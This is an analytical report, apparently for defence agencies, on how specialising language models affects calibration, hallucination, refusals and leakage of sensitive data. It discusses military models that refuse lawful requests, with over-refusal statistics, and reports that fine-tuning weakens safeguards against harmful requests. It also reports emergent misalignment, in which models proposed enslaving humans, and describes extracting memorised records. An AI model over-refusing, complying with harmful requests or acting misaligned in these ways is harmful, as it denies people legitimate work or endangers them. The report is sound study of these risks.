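In the FINCH experiments, Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and tested its calibration by asking it to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, in its answers about common misconceptions. The Brier score, also out of 100 and worse when higher, rose by 14.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.9 with LoRA and 9.1 with FINCH. The methods that worsened the score least also taught the model very few of the new facts.

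A Brier score can worsen because a model gives more wrong answers or because its confidence is less well calibrated. If a model reports 90% confidence for every answer, each point of lost accuracy raises the score by 0.8 points (0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8). Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on this test by 13.9 points, which would account for about 11 points of the 14.7-point increase in the Brier score. With FINCH, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, which would account for about 2 points of the 9.1-point increase. These estimates are rough because real confidence figures vary, but they suggest that FINCH protects accuracy much better than calibration, so developers who have prevented forgetting still need to check calibration separately.

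### Ways to restore calibration

The simplest repair is to adjust the confidence figures without changing the model's weights. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to total 100%. With T = 2, a split of 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. The evaluator chooses T using a set of questions with known answers. The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. However, a value of T chosen on routine reports may be wrong for reports from a new theatre, where the model makes more mistakes.

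Label smoothing changes the training target so that the model is no longer rewarded for raising the probability of the expected word to 100%. With a smoothing rate of 10%, training aims for a probability of roughly 90% for that word and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained several families of open models with and without label smoothing and found that it reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

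Label smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights than in the 8 billion version. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary is less able to become overconfident, because the size of its internal signals limits how sharply it can favour one word. Smoothing then has less overconfidence to remove. It also applies the same target to every example, so there is no particular reason to expect it to lower confidence most on the doubtful ones.

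Training on confidence itself can improve the ranking too. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer each training question several times and recorded how often the answers agreed. They then measured its accuracy at each level of agreement and fine-tuned the model to state that figure with its answer. On new school mathematics questions, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Across three subjects, accuracy hardly changed.

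This is strong evidence that fine-tuning does not have to damage calibration, since the training rewarded the model for stating its confidence accurately. However, the model started with an unusually poor ECE of 0.75, which means it was nearly always wrong while claiming to be nearly sure, so few agencies should expect such a large improvement. The gains were smaller in medicine and law, which the training had not covered. Training the model to state a percentage also did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, unless the training included both tasks. An agency would therefore do best to train the model on the agency's own kind of question and on the form of confidence its analysts will use.

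### Whether new facts encourage invented answers

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know made it more likely to hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. If so, this is a problem for agencies, because unpublished facts are a large part of what they want to teach a model.

Later experiments have reproduced the effect and largely explained it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall like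 this when they trained the model only on known facts.

"Hallucination" here means only a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, which is a kind of forgetting. The experiment did not test whether the model became more willing to invent answers about things it had never known, which is what most people would take the claim to mean.

Kaplan and colleagues found evidence against the popular explanation that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. They trained a model on invented places assigned to countries, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Both kinds were equally new to the model, so a learned habit of guessing should have done similar harm in each case. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than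 4 with the codes. The small drop with the codes also counts against the idea that the model had run out of capacity to store facts.

The harm seems to come from overlap between names. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a table of weights, in which a vector k (a list of numbers) represents each place. Training on a new fact about place j changes the score of each possible answer for an old place h by

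(a term that depends on the answers) × (k_j · k_h).

The product k_j · k_h is large when the model represents the two places similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes the model slightly more likely to place Milan there too, but using a random code instead of a realistic name hardly affects Milan. As the invented names became gradually less realistic, the damage from 10,000 facts fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. Military material could be a hard case, because new equipment and units often have names very like the old ones.

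Their remedy resembles the penalty used with replay. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised departures from that copy's predictions while the model learned the new facts. This reduced the fall from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. An agency that wants to teach only a format can train just the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. When they trained only these layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

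Other results suggest that the choice of training examples also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people and gave each a birth year, death year, university and field of study. When all the training examples of one kind of fact, such as university, were new, accuracy on previously learned facts of that kind fell by more than half. Mixing in known universities made the decline much more gradual. Dang and colleagues traced the errors to the model paying less attention to the person's name in the question, and found that including a small amount of known material near the end of training largely restored that attention.

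For an agency, this means that a training set on unit locations, for example, should include some locations the model already knows, though that may not be enough. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that replaying old facts only partly prevented the damage from training on new people. It also found that models start making confident false predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as they learn facts about familiar ones, which is closer to invention in the ordinary sense. On realistic instruction data, where new facts are less concentrated, Kaplan and colleagues measured a fall of 7.4 points from the peak, which left the model only 2.6 points below where it started. The claim is right for concentrated sets of new facts and ordinary fine-tuning, but the harm is much smaller with other training setups.

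### Directive 203 and the meaning of "likely"

American intelligence analysts rarely give percentages to policymakers. They use set phrases, which Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines as ranges of probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued the current version of the directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table compares the directive's ranges with the median probabilities that respondents to a public survey assigned to similar phrases. The survey figures come from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

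| Terms in Directive 203 | Official range | Survey median |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 2% ("almost no chance") |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 5% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 20% ("unlikely"), 10% ("improbable") |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% ("about even") |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 70% (both) |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 90% ("highly likely") |
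| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 95% ("almost certain") |

Most of the medians fall within the official range, but the typical reader takes "improbable" to mean 10%, while an analyst following the directive means at least 20%. A general model learns these words from ordinary text, so it could easily make the same mistake.

General models understand such phrases fairly well. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 expressions and found that their answers largely matched human readings. Answers varied most for "possible", which the directive doesn't use. Older models were less consistent. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some phrases but not others, and that their readings shifted when the prompt was in a Chinese context or assigned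 a gendered role.

A phrase such as "likely" is harder to interpret in a report than in isolation. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models tended to mix up a speaker's uncertainty with their own. If a source considers an attack likely and the model's training suggests otherwise, the model may interpret the source's "likely" as a lower probability than the source meant. Specialisation could make this worse by giving the model stronger expectations about the adversary, though none of these studies tested a model trained on intelligence material.

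Intelligence agencies also use "confidence" in a different sense. In Directive 203, likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence describes how good the basis for that judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them, but analysts still confuse the two. National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019 and released later, criticised the directive for never defining the confidence levels and reported that agencies used different criteria for them.

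A language model adds a third quantity, the chance that its own answer is correct. If a model answers "likely" and gives that word a probability of 98%, the figure applies to its choice of word, not to the chance of the event or the quality of the sources. Displaying it as "high confidence" would mislead an analyst. A safer design would have the model give a percentage for the event and explain the quality of the sources separately. Ordinary software could then choose the official term that matches the percentage and store the number for later testing.

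### Testing "likely" when outcomes stay unknown

An evaluator can test the model's use of "likely" by collecting all the events it called likely and checking whether between 55% and 80% of them happened. This requires knowing the outcomes, but intelligence questions often concern secrets, and the answers may never be known. ODNI says in the directive that accuracy can be assessed only when the necessary information is available.

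Suppose a model rates 100 events as "likely", and the agency learns the outcome of 60, of which 45 happened. That is 75%, which is inside the official range for "likely". But the true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the other 40 events happened, to 85%, if all of them did. The model could therefore be overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, even before allowing for chance.

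The known outcomes may also be a biased sample. An invasion is hard to miss, but an agency may never be able to confirm that a suspected weapons programme did not exist. Suppose that 50 of the 100 events really happened, and the agency learns the outcome of 90% of those but only 30% of the others. It then counts 45 events that happened and 15 that did not, which gives the same 75%, even though the true rate is 50% and the correct term would have been "roughly even chance".

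The best way to avoid testing a model on answers it has already seen is to choose questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, such as whether a navy will hold an exercise before the end of June, and have the model answer before that date. Past cases are easier to find, but they are safe to use only if they are later than the model's training data. Such questions are easier to settle than many that policymakers ask, so good calibration on naval exercises doesn't guarantee good calibration on a leader's intentions.

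If the agency eventually learns the answers to 90% of its questions about troop movements but only 30% of those about leaders, the evaluator can give each answered question about leaders three times the weight. This corrects the mix of topics but not the bias towards noticing events that happened. To address that bias, the agency could make a special effort to settle a random sample of the unresolved questions, which would be expensive but would show how far the unknown cases differ from the known ones.

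Some tests of calibration can be run without knowing the outcomes. The chance of a coup by June cannot exceed the chance of one by December, and the chances that a missile test will and will not happen must add up to 100%. A model that breaks these rules cannot be well calibrated on all those questions, though a model that follows them can still be badly wrong, for example by being consistently too pessimistic.

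Missing outcomes matter less when the agency only wants to know whether specialisation has made the model worse. Suppose the general model gives an event a probability p and the specialised model gives it q. The difference between their Brier scores is q² − p² if the event does not happen and (1 − q)² − (1 − p)² if it does. These two values differ by 2|p − q|, so the outcome has little effect on the comparison when the models nearly agree. With p = 0.70 and q = 0.75, the outcome changes the difference between the scores by only 0.10, but it changes the general model's own score by 0.40. The evaluator can therefore concentrate on finding outcomes for the questions where the two models disagree most.

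## Refusals and other safety behaviour after specialisation

General-purpose models refuse requests that look dangerous. Further training can change which requests they refuse, whether or not the developer intended it.

An agency may well want a specialised model to refuse less often, but it should want to keep the model's admissions of ignorance and its warnings. Suppose an officer asks a model to plan a strike on an ammunition depot. The model refuses if it replies that it won't help with violence. It admits ignorance if it replies that the file contains no map of the depot, or if it abstains because its confidence is low. It gives a warning if it writes the plan and points out that a hospital stands 80 metres from the depot.

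Software that counts refusals by searching replies for "I can't" will wrongly include "I can't find a fuel figure in this report", which is a statement that information is missing. A developer who trained a model to lower that count could teach it to invent the fuel figure.

### The two refusal errors

A false refusal is declining legitimate work. Wrongful compliance is doing something the model should have declined, such as writing a report that conceals civilian deaths. The overall refusal rate mixes the two:

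refusal rate = s × f + (1 − s) × (1 − c),

where s is the share of requests that are legitimate, f is the share of those that the model refuses, and c is the share of the other requests that it carries out. Many combinations of f and c give the same refusal rate. In this invented example, an agency puts 100 requests to each of three models. Of these, 80 are legitimate and 20 are not.

| Invented model | Total refusals | False refusals (of 80) | Wrongful compliance (of 20) |
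|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 34 | 16 | 2 |
| Specialised model A | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Specialised model B | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Both specialised models refused 20 requests, down from 34. Model A accepted 14 more legitimate requests, while Model B accepted only two more and carried out 12 more requests that it should have declined.

Whoever decides which requests are legitimate has to consider who is asking. A bomb-disposal technician, for example, has good reason to ask how a particular device detonates. The operators of a public chatbot usually can't distinguish the technician from other users, but the operators of a military network know who their users are.

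### The case for fewer refusals

General models often decline questions that soldiers may lawfully ask. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. US Army veterans wrote the questions. The models answered between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7% (DeepSeek R1) of them. GPT-5.2 refused 95%. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% with reasoning turned off and 83% with it turned on.

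The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these are not refusal rates for ordinary staff work. If one request in a hundred is of this kind, a model that refuses 95% of them refuses about 1% of all requests. That could still matter a great deal if the refused requests include the urgent ones.

The software passed a reply to a judge model only if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". The judge sorted it as a refusal, an admission of ignorance or a deflection (a vague or evasive reply). A vague reply without such a phrase counted as an answer, so the share of useful answers is probably lower than reported. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but they could share the same errors. FitzGerald and colleagues had not yet checked them against human labels.

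FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that general models refuse too much, but one of their results is unflattering to the company. Its military fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b hardly changed how often the model refused the veterans' questions. The original refused 97.0% of them, and the fine-tuned version, EdgeRunner 20B, refused 96.7%. Another of the company's models, fine-tuned from Mistral Small 3.2, refused only 34%. The starting model may therefore matter more than the military training, although the results include no figure for the Mistral model before fine-tuning.

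FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military models should reach zero refusals because military action is inherently violent and soldiers must understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. One could add that commanders have legal advisers and answer for their decisions, while a commercial model's rules must suit anonymous members of the public.

The case against false refusals is strong, but a model that never refuses would also carry out every improper request. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an office that hands some of their work to such a model loses that check. An enemy can also capture a laptop with the model on it. In borderline cases a warning is often better than a refusal, because the officer gets the plan and also learns about a problem with it, such as a hospital it would put at risk.

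The other objection is that training a model to refuse less may weaken its judgement elsewhere. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can, under certain conditions, also make it comply with harmful ones. An agency might use this kind of training to reduce false refusals, so it also needs to measure how often the model complies with harmful requests.

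### Claude Gov and "minimal refusal rates"

The drop in refusals that Anthropic described for Claude Gov is fairly narrow, since it concerns classified material. A classification marking may be a sign of a leak on a public chatbot, but it is routine in the top-secret environments where, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Claude Gov can operate. Anthropic said the models had the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement doesn't include figures for how often they refuse legitimate requests or answer ones they should refuse.

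The blogger thezvi, drawing on public and private sources, supports the narrow reading in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (March 2026). He reports that Claude Gov still refused some requests, and that Anthropic ran separate classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later analysis.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted a broader reduction in refusals from OpenAI. In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document, version P00003, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft proposed by the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the language and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase was in the final contract.

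The contract records are confusing. The Intercept asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

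The documents are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon proposed the phrase, and OpenAI's own account supports this, but they don't show whether the final contract included it. The Intercept (2026) was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks when it published the documents, so it could not check whether the Pentagon had asked those companies for the same thing.

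In February, OpenAI had said publicly in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it was not providing "guardrails off" models and was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It also said that it kept full control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check how people use the model. A model that rarely refuses could still operate behind such checks, so the statement doesn't show how often the model itself would decline. OpenAI added that other laboratories, which it did not name, had reduced or removed their safeguards. If it meant Anthropic, thezvi's account contradicts the claim.

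Whatever the final contract says, "minimal refusal rates" is a poor specification, because models A and B in the table meet it equally well. A better clause would limit false refusals on an agreed set of lawful requests and also cap wrongful compliance.

### How harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to follow harmful instructions even when its developer did not intend to change what it refuses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

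After training on one collection of harmless instructions, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on Dolly, a second such collection, had a similar but smaller effect. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. As with other kinds of forgetting, lower learning rates and larger batches generally did less damage.

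Replay only partly helped. When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Even the lowest rate was more than three times the original 5.5%. These tests did not measure whether the added examples made the models refuse more legitimate requests.

Fine-tuning can still weaken refusals in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests. A training method designed to preserve the internal signals behind refusals reduced this weakening but slightly lowered accuracy on the new task.

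However, specialisation does not always make a model less safe. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm, to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. A judge model checked each response against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Overall, the 14 medical models tested were not significantly safer than their general counterparts. Medical training made some families of models safer and others less safe.

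Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure. The pairs measure both compliance with harmful instructions and refusal of harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the harmful set but fail the harmless one.

There is less public evidence about military models. EdgeRunner 20B still refused nearly all the veterans' questions, so specialisation had not removed its safeguards. But those questions were all meant to be legitimate, and a model can refuse them while complying with harmful requests that use milder language.

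### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to refusals, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The first report appeared in February 2025, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model scored the replies for harm.

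The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some replies proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice that users had not asked for. The rate was about 50% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

In two control experiments, training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is the intent the examples imply, as well as their content. If so, an agency that trains a model on malicious software should state the legitimate purpose in each example, though these experiments did not use military data.

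A refusal test would probably miss the problem, because the models trained on insecure code typically kept refusing openly harmful requests even though they gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Models trained to stop refusing showed roughly the opposite pattern, so an evaluator needs to test for each problem separately.

Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. One study that Betley and colleagues review found the effect only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. If that holds more widely, a few bad documents in a large archive would be unlikely to cause the effect.

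Later work has made the effect look less uniform. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was broad but varied between test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training could quickly reverse the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

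*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models across thirteen training datasets, with matched harmless datasets as controls. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, so an agency would want to know, for instance, whether its model had become deceptive or had started giving reckless advice.

It's unclear how much of this applies to government models. Most of the datasets were at least partly written by language models, and Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict practical harm. Accurate manuals and doctrine resemble the secure code more than the insecure code. The risk is greater if many of the training answers are harmful, perhaps because an adversary tampered with them or an unreliable language model wrote them.

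### ARMOR 2025

A model needs some knowledge of military rules to refuse the right requests. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test of that knowledge from three American sources: the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training document on rules of engagement (when and how soldiers may use force), and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as financial disclosure.

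Language models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families turned individual rules into multiple-choice questions. Human reviewers then checked that the source supported the marked answer and ruled out the others. The final test has 519 questions in 12 categories. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to that advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian deaths rule out the attack and that the law does not restrict it.

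Average accuracy across the categories ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Chance could explain most of the gaps among the top ten models, since the standard error of a score near 95% on 519 questions is about one point. Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Six models refused 0.4% to 1.7% of the questions, and the rest refused none.

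The low refusal rates are largely due to how the questions were worded. Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to avoid violence, so that violent words alone would not cause refusals. GPT-5 Mini refused none of their 519 questions but 94.7% of the 221 that veterans wrote for FitzGerald and colleagues. Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday military work, because the first test mostly avoids the language that triggers refusals and the second deliberately includes it. Johns and colleagues also counted any reply that did not map to A, B or C as a refusal, so some of the refusals they recorded may have been formatting mistakes.

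The larger limitation is that the test includes no improper requests. Johns and colleagues treat every refusal as an error, so the test cannot measure wrongful compliance, and a model that scored 100% could still draft an unlawful order on request.

Multiple choice also makes the rules easier to apply. The question about the 15 civilians makes clear that the issue is civilian harm and includes the correct rule among the options. A model planning an attack would have to notice the civilians in a long document and raise the issue itself, and the models in MA-Bench often omitted facts from their documents. Johns and colleagues say that the test does not cover long-term planning, deception by an adversary or the full complexity of command, and that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

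*ARMOR 2025* is still useful for comparing a model before and after specialisation. A lower score after training on doctrine would be a clear sign of damage. To test for wrongful compliance as well, an evaluator could add paired requests like those of Nakao and Takemoto. One request in a pair might ask for an order to search houses for weapons and give receipts for anything taken, and the other for an order to seize the owners' valuables as punishment. The model should write the first order and decline to write the second.

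## Training on sensitive data compared with retrieving it

An agency can train a model on sensitive data, as the Pentagon has discussed doing with classified data, or keep the data in documents that the model retrieves when needed. Retrieval is usually better for individual facts, because an agency can trace, correct and restrict a document far more easily than a change to a model's billions of weights. Training is more useful for skills, such as understanding a dialect.

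### Sources, updates and missing documents

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and picks out the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

A retrieval system can show an analyst which passages the model received. The CIA's chief technology officer said that analysts must be able to mark with absolute certainty where information comes from (Fortune, 2024). A model answering from its weights provides no such record. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in weights is hard to trace to a source and expensive to update.

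In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, proposes training a model on classified libraries and then not allowing it to answer from memory. Software can't strictly enforce that rule, because the model's weights produce every word of the answer, whatever documents are in the prompt. A list of cited passages therefore does not prove that the answer came from them, and an analyst still has to open the cited report and check that it supports the claim.

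Information is easier to update when the model retrieves it from documents. If doctrine changes, the agency replaces a file, and the next answer can use the new version. The agency can also delete a report that turns out to be false. A model trained on the old text needs more training, which may cause it to forget some of what it learned earlier, and then must be tested again.

The main weakness of retrieval is that the search may miss the right document. If it returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote the wrong passage, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts it. Overall accuracy is

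h × a + (1 − h) × b,

where h is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, a is the model's accuracy on those questions, and b is its accuracy on the rest. In an invented example with h at 80%, a at 95% and b at 30%, accuracy is 82%. A specialised model that gets 75% right from memory does worse than this, but it would do better if h fell below 69%. A bad passage can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it, so b may be lower than the model's score with no documents at all.

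### Experiments on fine-tuning and retrieval

Two experiments reached nearly opposite results. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three models with about 7 billion weights about events of 2024, which were too recent to be in the models' original training data. Each question required combining several facts. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) gave 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam to Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, and to its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions with four options.

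| Questions | General model | With retrieval | After further training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events of 2024 (Llama-2-7B) | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% (raw text) or 83.2% (questions and answers) | Not tested |
| Medical exam (Gemma 3 4B) | 46.4% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Retrieval helped so much with the 2024 events because the document store contained the articles the questions came from. Buskila's store held explanations from a different medical exam, and many of the questions required reasoning about a patient more than looking up a fact. Retrieval still changed many of the general model's answers, correcting 156 that had been wrong and making 145 wrong that had been right. The search returned at least one passage 96% of the time, so there was rarely an empty result to indicate that the store had nothing useful.

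The 83.2% for fine-tuning should be interpreted with caution because the model had trained on questions about the events in the test. Two language models wrote questions about the same passages, and Yang and colleagues used one model's questions for training and the other's for testing. The fine-tuned model may also have learned quirks of machine-written multiple-choice questions. An agency could generate training questions from its archive in the same way, but not from reports it has not yet received. Continued pretraining on the raw articles, which requires no questions, added only 4 to 7 points.

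Adding retrieval to the medical model lowered its score by 1.9 points, a drop that chance could explain. But nobody had trained that model specifically to use retrieved passages. In a small test, *FedRAG* (2025) fine-tuned a model for this skill and raised its score, averaged over two runs, from 22.0% to 30.5%. A developer can also train the embedding model to find better passages. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) found that several ways of training the embedding model and the language model improved results about equally but required very different amounts of computing. An agency could do much of this training on unclassified documents and keep its classified ones in the retrieval store.

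### Medical models and their general originals

Earlier evidence from medicine suggests that specialising a model can make it less accurate. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. The rest were ties. An earlier version, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered seven medical models and mostly exam-style questions. In that version, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons and lost 38.2%.

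Developers of medical models had reported better results partly because of how they ran their tests. Some never compared a medical model with the general model it was built from, and others used one fixed prompt for every model. When Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, much of the apparent advantage disappeared. They also suggest that the general models may already have been trained on the same public medical articles.

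Medical training did help a little when Jeong and colleagues went on to fine-tune both models in each pair on the exam questions. The medical versions gained 1.6% in accuracy on average, but they gained nothing on clinical notes. Later models seem to have benefited more. Without retrieval, the two models in Buskila's experiment differed on 375 questions, and MedGemma was right on 231 of them. The biomedical version of Qwen3-8B that Alkaeed and colleagues tested had an even larger lead on exam questions. However, Buskila gave both models the same prompt, a practice Jeong and colleagues had warned about, and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

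The medical results are probably a better guide to training on published doctrine than to training on secret reports.

### Why models reproduce sensitive records

Memorisation is the storage of particular training examples in a model's weights, sometimes so exactly that a user can get the model to reproduce them. It happens because ordinary training penalises poor predictions. Learning a general rule can help a model predict what follows "the convoy carried", but because no rule predicts an informant's phone number, the model can lower the penalty on it only by storing it. A single appearance can be enough, because the penalty on a surprising string is high and tends to cause a large change in the weights. Each repetition pushes the weights further in the same direction.

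Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often fine-tuned models reproduce sensitive data, using 800 email addresses and phone numbers. They put each one into the fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the model with the preceding words and checked whether it produced the correct address or number. They recovered 16.4% of the values from Llama-3.2-1B after 5 repetitions, 64.4% after 10 and 94.7% after 20. They recovered almost none from Gemma-3-1B after 10 repetitions, but 61.7% after 50.

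A model can leak a value that appears only once in its fine-tuning data. Noor and colleagues recovered few or none of these values, but *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports recovering 33.5% of the phone numbers that appeared once in Llama-3.2-1B's fine-tuning data, and 44.8% for another small model. Noor and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B, so the risk must depend heavily on how the model is trained and attacked.

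These models are tiny by current standards. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that larger models reproduced more personal data overall, but that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount reproduced by models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

Intelligence archives may be especially exposed, because many different reports can mention the same source or unit. Removing duplicate documents would not eliminate those repetitions. An agency also can't rely on a quick statistical check to find the records at risk. Noor and colleagues tried three scores that measure memorisation, and the best one distinguished extractable values from the rest with an AUC of only 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. The agency would have to attack its own model to find out which records can be extracted.

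### Need-to-know

Intelligence agencies restrict each secret to people who need it for their work, even among staff with the same clearance. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst who has no need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's AI assistant were trained on all of an agency's secrets, he says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond's company sells software that prepares documents for retrieval, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but its technical reasoning is sound.

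With retrieval, ordinary software can check the analyst's permissions before it searches. If the analyst does not have permission to see the Chinese reports, they never reach the model, so no wording of the question can extract them. This protection depends on correct labels and permissions, and on the system not keeping one user's documents in memory when it serves the next user.

With training, every record can influence the same weights, which process every user's questions. A developer can train the model to refuse the Iraq analyst's questions about China, but that refusal is only a learned tendency, which unusual wording or later fine-tuning may weaken. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that giving a model less information in the prompt does not remove any from its weights, so leaving out the China reports does not help either. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class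 Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities.

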